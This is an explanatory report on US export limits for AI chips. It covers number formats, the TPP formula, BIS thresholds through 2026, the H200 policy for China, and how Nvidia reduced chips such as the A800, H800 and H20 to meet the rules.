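# Export limits on AI chip precision and performance, and their effect on AI development in restricted countries

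## What does it mean to limit a chip's precision or performance?

Export limits on AI chips forbid companies from selling processors above a set performance level to buyers in certain countries without a government licence. An AI chip is a processor designed or widely used for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip originally designed for video games. The United States has had such limits since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, stopped sales to China of the fastest data-centre chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. BIS aimed the rules mainly at China, but they also cover Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

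Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) a chip uses to represent each number. Performance is mostly throughput, the number of operations a chip can do per second, though the speed at which data reaches the chip also matters. The same chip runs faster on shorter numbers, and the legal measure, total processing performance (TPP), combines precision and throughput by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers.

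### The arithmetic of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. Most layers multiply that list by a matrix of weights to produce a new list. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. For every token, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes a million multiplications and about as many additions.

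Chip makers build circuits for this multiply-and-add step and count it as two operations. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues trace how these circuits grew in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Nvidia's first Tensor Core, a unit for matrix arithmetic released in 2017, multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-adds.

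Running a token through the model therefore costs about 2 operations per parameter. Training costs more, because the model's guess at the next token is only the start. The training software compares the guess with the real text and works backwards through the layers, and there each layer needs two further matrix multiplications. One works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer before it can be corrected in turn, and the other how it depends on the weights. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, sets out these three multiplications for each such layer. At 2 operations apiece they give a common rule of thumb:

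training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The model in Nvidia's report has 12 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule, training took 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A single chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need 57 years. A thousand of them would need three weeks, provided they lost no time exchanging data. This is a small run by current standards. According to the report, training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops (a yottaflop is 10²⁴ operations), which is at least a dozen times as much.

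The rule is approximate. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count. Sustained speed is also lower than the theoretical peak that makers advertise, and engineers call the share of the peak that a real run reaches its utilisation. Speed is still an obvious thing to restrict, because if the chips are half as fast and nothing else changes, the run takes twice as long or needs twice as many chips.

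### How a chip stores a number

Computers keep most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. A number format divides its bits into a sign, an exponent and a fraction (also called the mantissa), and the chip reads them as

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + fraction)

The bias is a fixed offset that lets the exponent go negative; with *k* exponent bits it is 2^(*k*−1) − 1. Take 6.5, which equals 1.625 × 2². In the 16-bit format FP16 the bias is 15, so the exponent field holds 17 and the fraction field holds 0.625. (The smallest numbers, zero among them, follow a slightly different formula.)

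A format's exponent bits determine its range, the distance between the smallest and largest numbers it can hold, and its fraction bits determine how closely spaced its values are. With *m* fraction bits, a format has 2^*m* evenly spaced values from one power of two up to but not including the next. From 4 up to 8, FP16 has 1,024 values, while FP4 has only 4 and 6, so 6.5 rounds to 6.

| Format | Bits: sign / exponent / fraction | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Typical use |
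|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Scientific simulation |
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷ | Running sums and the master copy of the weights |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/128 | Training and running models |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 1/1,024 | Training with rescaled values; running models |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 1/8 | Weights and activations |
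| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 / 5 / 2 | 57,344 | 1/4 | Gradients |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 1/2 | Running models; recently also training |

The bit counts for FP64 come from the survey *Resource-Efficient Deep Learning* (2021), and those for FP32 and the two 16-bit formats come from *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic exactly. BF16 is FP32 with sixteen fraction bits removed. It keeps FP32's full range but is less precise than FP16. That tradeoff suits training, where the numbers differ enormously in size.

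FP8 comes in two versions for the same reason. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, recommended the more precise E4M3 for weights and activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and the wider-range E5M2 for gradients (the numbers the training software uses to adjust each weight). The proposal also dropped E4M3's bit patterns for infinity, and most of those for invalid results, to raise its largest value from 240 to 448.

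FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. It works only because chips attach a shared scale factor to each small block of numbers. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, sixteen numbers share one 8-bit factor, which raises the storage needed to about 4.5 bits per number.

Serious training runs use the short formats for only part of the work. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) describes the usual practice for FP8, which is to convert numbers to the short format just before a matrix multiplication and keep the results in a longer one. Nvidia's FP4 run kept the master copy of the weights in FP32, along with the gradients added up over many batches. So "training in FP8" or "in FP4" means that most of the multiplying happens in that format. Developers accept this extra complexity because the short formats are faster. They moved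 first to FP16 and BF16 and then, as *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) recounts, to FP8, which doubles throughput on modern chips. Nvidia's report lists FP4 at four times the speed of BF16 on its GB200 chips and six times on the newer GB300.

High precision is therefore a misleading guide to a chip's value. FP64 serves physics and engineering, and AI developers hardly need it. To limit AI development, export rules need to restrict fast low-precision arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP64 speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company gave space on the chip to shorter formats. Which chip is faster can then depend on the format. In their comparison of the best chips of 2025, AMD's was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in FP64 but only 1.12 times as fast in FP16, while Nvidia's was seven times as fast in FP32.

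A government can withhold chips with circuits for a number format, but it can't withhold the format itself, which is a convention that anyone can write. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists formats from standards bodies, Nvidia and Tesla, as well as an 8-bit format called HiFloat8 from Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips are a leading domestic alternative to Nvidia's. On chips without circuits for a format, software can still imitate its lower precision, but the calculations run no faster. Micikevicius and colleagues ran their own FP8 experiments this way, rounding numbers to FP8 values and then calculating in 16 bits.

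### Four things a rule can limit

An export rule can limit a chip's number formats, throughput, memory bandwidth or interconnect. In training, the available number formats determine how coarse the multiplications can be, and so how much speed a developer can gain from using shorter numbers. Throughput determines how long the multiplications take. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its own memory, determines how long the arithmetic circuits sit idle waiting for weights and activations. The interconnect links the thousands of chips in a cluster so that they can exchange partial results and gradients at every step.

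These do not simply add up, since a run goes only as fast as its slowest part allows. Cutting throughput slows a run little if the circuits were already waiting for memory. Such waiting has become more of a risk over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that between 2007 and 2025, the FP16 throughput of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years. Bandwidth grew this slowly even with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and that nearly all top AI chips now use.

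US officials look at most of these specifications. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants the more lenient review for sales to China to state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, amount of memory in the package and peak power draw. The list does not include number formats, which count only through the bit length in the TPP.

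### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Developers use AI chips for three kinds of work, and a given limit hurts some more than others. Pretraining is the first large run, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The 6-operations rule describes this stage well, and of the three it most needs many chips working in sync.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers may show it examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems, score the attempts and strengthen whatever led to the better ones. In the second method, the model must generate a lot of text before each update, so the chips spend much of their time generating text and comparatively little adjusting weights.

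Inference, or running the finished model for its users, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, because it needs no backward pass. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token. The weights of a 12-billion-parameter model take up 24 gigabytes in BF16, 12 in FP8 and about 7 in NVFP4. Because the chip fetches so much data for so little calculation, memory bandwidth often matters more than throughput, and a shorter format helps by reducing the amount of data to fetch. Operators reduce the problem by answering many users at once, so that the chip can use each fetch of the weights for all of them.

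### Who restricts whom

BIS controls chip exports through licences. An exporter describes the chip, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits and may still refuse it.

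"Restricted countries" here means those in Country Group D:5, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* uses for countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan, according to the news site CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Russia, Belarus and Venezuela also belong to it. Membership changes with the State Department's embargoes. BIS removed Cambodia on February 3, 2026, through its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it in much the same way.

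The limits can apply to buyers outside the restricted countries. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an embargoed country or Macau. This includes the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The limits also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology.

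BIS normally reviews license applications for the embargoed countries under a presumption of denial, with one large exception. Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications case by case for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but no longer Nvidia's best. Among other strict conditions, a maker's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Russia and Iran have no such exception, and Iran is also under a general trade embargo from the US Treasury.

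The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19 and requires licences for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from the embargoed countries. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term.) As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers pass chips on. These five are not restricted countries in the sense used here, and American companies operating there can be exempt.

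Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the gap the rules create by dividing the TPP of the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States by that of the best one Nvidia could export. The ratio was 23.6 under the 2025 rules, and 3.54 once the US government had agreed to let H200s go to approved customers. It compares single chips, so it doesn't measure how much a limit slows the training of a model. A developer can buy more of the slower chips, and memory and links between chips may matter as much as arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues state that their estimate assumes the controls work and no company outside the controls' reach sells comparable chips. Officials use the term "foreign availability" for the principle that a control loses its point when the buyer can get similar goods elsewhere. The effect of the limits therefore also depends on whether Chinese factories, sellers in third countries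 or rented data centres abroad already provide comparable chips.

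## How does export law measure a chip?

BIS decides which AI chips need a licence mainly by their TPP. The formula, as Del Sozzo and colleagues give it, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each multiply-add conventionally counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the throughput that makers advertise, in trillions of operations per second. The bit length is that of the numbers being multiplied, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and keeps the running sum in FP32 gets a bit length of 16.

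Nvidia's A100, its best data-centre chip of 2020, can do 156 trillion FP16 multiply-adds a second. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, which makes 312 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16 bits in an FP16 number gives 4,992.

BIS counts only a chip's speed on dense data when calculating TPP. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can run up to twice as fast on sparse data, where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, because they can skip the zeros. Sales sheets often lead with the doubled figure. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second for the H100, its top chip of 2022, but the chip reaches only about 989 trillion on dense data, so its TPP is about 15,830 rather than 31,660. If a chip handles several number formats, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

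The table applies the formula to the makers' published specifications. Each cell gives the dense throughput in trillions of operations per second, followed by that number times the bit length.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 → 2,368 | 296 → 2,368 | none | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 → 4,992 | 624 → 4,992 | 1,248 → 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 → 15,830 | 1,979 → 15,830 | none | about 15,830 |
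| AMD MI325X | 1,307 → 20,900 | 2,615 → 20,900 | none | about 20,900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 → 36,000 | 4,500 → 36,000 | 14,000 → 56,000 | about 56,000 |

The H100 and H200 share a row because they have the same arithmetic circuits and differ only in memory. The A100 has no circuits for FP8 or FP4, so its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are for whole-number arithmetic, which also counts under the export rules. The B300 figures are rounded, and Nvidia's numbers differ slightly between server versions.

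### Why the bit length is in the formula

If a chip's score didn't account for bit length, a maker could multiply the score by switching to shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues find this fault in "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU progress named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The measure compares old chips' speed in FP16 with new chips' speed in FP4, which gives a rate of progress nearly double the rate the researchers find.

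The weighting removes this effect in most of the table. The H100 is twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, but FP8 numbers are half as long, so speed multiplied by length is the same for both. The speed doubles because the wiring that feeds the arithmetic circuits carries a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, and so delivers twice as many numbers when each is half as long.

An H200 has the same TPP score in BF16 and FP8, but a developer who moves a training run from BF16 to FP8 can make it up to twice as fast. As developers have learned to train in shorter formats, a fixed TPP threshold has therefore come to allow more training than it did when BIS set it.

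Even when weighted by its 64-bit length, FP64 speed hardly affects TPP. The H100 does at most 67 trillion FP64 operations per second, which multiplied by 64 gives a score of 4,288, far below its 16-bit score. The B300's FP64 score is only about 80. A maker can therefore cut FP64 speed without changing the chip's TPP, as Nvidia did in the H800, a version of the H100 for China.

FP4 breaks the pattern in the other direction. When a circuit multiplies two fractions by long multiplication, the number of one-bit products it needs is roughly the square of their length in bits. FP16 numbers have 11 significant bits (the ten stored ones and the leading 1), so a multiplication takes 121 one-bit products. In the E4M3 version of FP8 it takes 16, and in FP4 only 4. A designer who can supply the circuits with enough data can therefore fit far more than twice as many FP4 multipliers as FP8 ones in the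 same space.

Nvidia's GB200 runs FP4 four times as fast as BF16, but FP4 numbers are a quarter as long, so the two formats get the same score under export law. Nvidia began to speed up FP4 by more than that with the B300, the chip in the GB300. The GB300 runs FP4 six times as fast as BF16, so FP4 scores 1.5 times as high.

FP4 alone therefore determines the B300's TPP. If Nvidia disabled FP4, the score would fall from about 56,000 to 36,000, and a developer training in FP8 would not notice any difference. The B300 would still exceed every threshold in force, but disabling FP4 could bring a smaller chip under one. A chip with only one of the B300's two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits, would score about 28,000 with FP4 and 18,000 without it, and one of the thresholds BIS now uses is 21,000.

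### The thresholds from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending a chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. The name TPP came later, but the calculation was the same. The A100 only just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s.

Because the limits covered only chips that met both conditions, a maker could avoid them by slowing a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia did this with the A800 and the H800, which it sold legally to China. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of about 15,830, more than three times the threshold.

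A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the test. It dropped the interconnect condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own, and the A800 and H800 came under control. It also added performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies in square millimetres. (Only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.)

Density matters because a chipmaker could avoid the TPP threshold by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a designer could split a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 mm² into two 400 mm² chips, each with a TPP of 4,000. Both would fall below the threshold, and a buyer could link them in a server. But each half has the same density as the original chip, 10, so a density limit that covers the original also covers the halves.

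The resulting tests for data-centre chips, which still apply, look like this:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| Less strict (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

For the less strict category, BIS created an exception that lets a company ship without a licence if it notifies the bureau first and the bureau does not object. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, need a licence only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

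In practice, the table limits unrestricted data-centre chips to a TPP below 2,400. A chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is unrestricted only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, and chip factories can't print a die larger than about 860 mm² in one exposure. A maker could join several dies together, but would then use a great deal of silicon for very little speed. Just below 2,400, the density has to stay under 3.2, which is possible with a 750 mm² die. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, is just within these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and an 814 mm² die that gives it a density of 2.9.

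The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirements for chips beyond China and Macau, to all embargoed countries and a further group of countries where BIS was concerned about diversion. For that further group, BIS presumes approval unless the buyer is owned by a company from Macau or an embargoed country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with compliance due from December 31, 2024. BIS reasoned that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth that HBM provides. The limit is a memory bandwidth of 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the memory stack, so a stack of 100 mm² may deliver no more than 200 GB/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exporters can generally still sell HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, but that HBM2e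 and everything newer is controlled.

The HBM limit applies to memory sold separately. A finished AI chip with HBM in its package is subject to the TPP and density tests instead. The limit therefore mainly affects companies that make their own AI chips and need to buy memory for them, and it has little effect on what Nvidia can sell.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI diffusion framework extended licensing requirements to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, but the chip thresholds stayed in force.

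### The H200 policy

The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept these thresholds and added a second, higher set. The more lenient review for China and Macau is open to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,830 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, also qualifies, with a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP less than half a percent below the limit. The B300 exceeds both limits, with a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s and a TPP nearly three times the maximum.

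BIS defined memory bandwidth so that a designer can't hide any of it. The figure covers both HBM inside the package and ordinary graphics memory outside it. The maker must count any path to memory as memory bandwidth unless it has counted that path as interconnect bandwidth.

The cap of half the US volume applies to each chip model separately. The total TPP of a model's exports to China and Macau may be at most half the total TPP of the chips of that model that the company has shipped to US customers since launch. Since every chip of a model has the same TPP, the company may export at most one chip for every two it ships to US customers. A chip designed only for China would have no US sales and so no allowance. According to the rule's summary, the policy also covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, which rules out a new single-die version of the B300.

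Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. They must rule out military use. A buyer that rents out computing needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the application. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so the H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter.

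By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries reached mainland China around August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips. Their US licences allowed up to 100,000 each.

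By then the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve every purchase, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips where they could, especially for inference. In Washington, by contrast, Kessler had pushed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

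By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. On the unofficial market in mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export limits, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

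On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and did not plan further sales. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, gave little more detail. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes him on "national security dynamics" that are changing the company's market.

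Kress put licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25 at $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. At the unofficial server price of a year earlier, about $38,000 per chip, that would buy very roughly 60,000 H200s. This estimate is consistent with reports that several large companies got about 10,000 each, and is only a tenth of the stockpile in Hong Kong. So far the policy has changed what US law allows Chinese companies to buy far more than it has changed what they have received.

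### How large is the gap?

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a gap of 23.6 times under the 2025 rules and 3.54 times with the H200 allowed. The size of the gap depends on which chip was the best Nvidia could export. They identified that chip for each year by calculating the TPP, density and link speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips since the mid-2000s and checking each chip against the 2022 and 2025 rules. Neither set of rules covers any chip released before 2019, but most chips released since 2020 fall under at least one.

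The ratios follow from the TPP figures above. The B300's TPP of about 56,000 is 23.6 times the H20's 2,368 and 3.54 times the H200's 15,830. Del Sozzo and colleagues find it interesting that the 2022 rule also produces a gap of 3.54. This is probably because the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under that rule was the H800, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H200.

Much of the gap comes from FP4. In FP8, the B300 scores 36,000, which is 2.3 times the H200's score and 15 times the H20's. These ratios are more relevant for developers who train in FP8, as many now do.

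The gap is smaller again when Del Sozzo and colleagues divide each chip's TPP by its price. A dollar buys 5.16 times as much TPP in B300s as in H20s, but only 2.57 times as much as in H200s. Allowing the H200 thus doubled the TPP a Chinese company could buy per dollar, at least on paper. The comparison leaves out electricity, buildings and networking, all of which cost more when a developer needs more chips for the same work.

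The estimates also apply to only one point in time. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government now required licences to export the H20, and the first licences came only in August. Nvidia has since begun to ship Vera Rubin, the successor to the B300's generation. The ceiling of 21,000 is fixed while the best American chip keeps getting faster, so the gap at the end of 2026 is wider than 3.54.

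### Objections to a theoretical peak

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip could do if its circuits never had to wait for data. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 exchanges data with its memory 43% faster and has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. This makes the H200 better for inference, which often depends on memory bandwidth. Until January 2026, BIS's published thresholds for finished chips did not distinguish between the two. The new bandwidth limit partly addresses this, but it only affects which chips get the more lenient review, not whether a chip needs a licence.

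Software is harder to put into a threshold. The MI325X has about a third more TPP than the H200, but its buyers depend on AMD's software, ROCm. Del Sozzo and colleagues rank ROCm behind Nvidia's CUDA in efficiency, adoption and third-party software support. They attribute a good part of Nvidia's success to CUDA and its libraries. Two chips with equal TPP may therefore need very different amounts of time and engineering work to train the same model.

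BIS has mostly defended its choices on grounds of clarity. After the 2022 rule, companies complained that only a few experts could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up legal sales to be safe. BIS rejected the first complaint but wrote in 2023 that, after long consultations with its technical advisory committees, it had changed the text to simplify the calculations. In its December 2024 rule, BIS conceded that carefully targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

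A theoretical peak has practical advantages for a regulator. An exporter can calculate it from the specification sheet before a sale, and the method is the same for every maker. A measured training speed would change with each software update, and a company could lower its score by tuning its software badly for the test.

Because the formula is simple, it also covers chips that hardly anyone would use to train a large model. TPP counts all the processing units on a chip, whatever the chip is for, and central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server, now contain matrix circuits. Each core in Intel's Xeon server processors with the AMX matrix unit can do 1,024 BF16 operations per clock cycle. A processor with 128 such cores, running at 3 billion cycles per second, reaches 393 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 6,300. That is higher than both the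 4,800 threshold and the A100's TPP, although the processor has less than half the A100's memory bandwidth.

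## How is a chip cut to fit under a limit, and can the cut be undone?

Designing a new chip takes years, so Nvidia has mostly sold China reduced versions of chips it already made. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, and in October BIS published the limits the chip was made to meet. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that when BIS tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia had samples of new chips for China within about three weeks. A reduced chip may still contain circuits capable of the original speed, and whether a buyer can get that speed back depends on how Nvidia turned those circuits off.

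### Fuses, firmware, drivers and contracts

The most durable method is to disable circuits permanently at the factory. Nvidia builds its chips from many identical blocks of cores, called multiprocessors, and a few on each large chip are usually faulty. After testing, the factory burns fuses that record which blocks must stay off. The H100's die has 144 multiprocessors, and Nvidia sells the main version with 132 of them working. The same step can turn off healthy circuits to bring a chip under a legal limit. Software can't restore a burnt fuse, and repairing one would mean working on microscopic circuits inside each chip's sealed package. But if firmware reads the fuses and enforces the limit, altering the firmware could remove the limit without repairing the fuses.

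A chipmaker can also leave parts out. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* described a possible chip with one of the B300's two compute dies, half its memory and half its memory bandwidth. Buyers could not switch the second die back on, because the chip would not contain it. Memory is easier to add to gaming cards, because it sits on the circuit board beside the processor. Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090 cards with 48 gigabytes instead of 24.

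Firmware is software stored on the card that configures the chip when it starts. Modern chips run it only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the H100 checks signatures against keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. To change the firmware, an owner needs Nvidia's secret signing key or a flaw in the check. Some makers use firmware limits because they can reverse them. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with dormant features that customers can pay to activate later.

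Limits in the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the card, are weaker because the driver runs on the owner's computer and the owner can replace it.

Contract terms do not change what a chip can do. Since 2017, Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card drivers has prohibited using the drivers in data centres, except for blockchain work. Even so, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reporting that Chinese operators use RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI.

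### What Nvidia cut and what it left

The table compares five Nvidia chips for China with the originals, named in brackets. Arrows point from the original's figure to the Chinese version's, and a single figure means Nvidia did not change that specification. Throughput is in trillions of dense operations per second.

| | A800 (A100) | H800 (H100) | H20 (H100) | RTX 4090 D (RTX 4090) | RTX 5090 D (RTX 5090) |
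|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 989 → 148 | 330 → 294 | 419 → under 300 |
| 8-bit | 624 | 1,979 | 1,979 → 296 | 661 → 588 | 838 → under 600 |
| 4-bit | 1,248 | none | none | 1,321 → 1,177 | 1,676 → 1,188 |
| FP32 | 19.5 | 67 | 67 → 44 | 83 → 74 | 105 |
| FP64 | 19.5 | 67 → 1 | 67 → 1 | 1.3 → 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 → 96 | 24 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 → 4,000 | 1,008 | 1,792 |
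| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 600 → 400 | 900 → 400 | 900 | 64 | 128 |

The figures for the data-centre chips come mainly from Nvidia's *A100 datasheet* and H100 data sheet, and from Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. The gaming card figures follow from Nvidia's published core counts, clock speeds and AI ratings. The two "under" figures are the most the RTX 5090 D can reach without a licence. The links are Nvidia's NVLink for the data-centre chips and ordinary PCIe slots for the gaming cards.

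The A800 has the smallest cut. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) states that it differs from the A100 only in NVLink speed. Each NVLink connection on both chips carries 50 GB/s. The A800's total is 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100, so it uses eight connections instead of twelve. The 2022 rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach its link-speed limit, which gave Nvidia a reason to make the cut hard to reverse. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

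For the H800, Nvidia cut NVLink speed again and nearly eliminated FP64. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained a model on H800s, attributes both cuts to regulatory compliance. The chip threshold did not require the FP64 cut. Nvidia more likely made it because of BIS's separate definition of a supercomputer, which depends partly on FP64 speed. Buyers could not restore the lost NVLink speed, but they could make up for some of it by sending more traffic over the network. The paper describes servers in which each of the eight H800s had its own fast network card for this purpose.

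Nvidia cut the H20 in the opposite way to the H800. After BIS dropped the link condition, Nvidia restored the full link speed of 900 GB/s, added memory and cut matrix arithmetic speed by 85%. FP32 speed on the ordinary cores fell by only a third. Disabling whole multiprocessors would have reduced both speeds by the same proportion, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix circuits in the multiprocessors that still work. The disabled circuits still count towards the die area, which lowers the chip's performance density and helps it pass the legal test.

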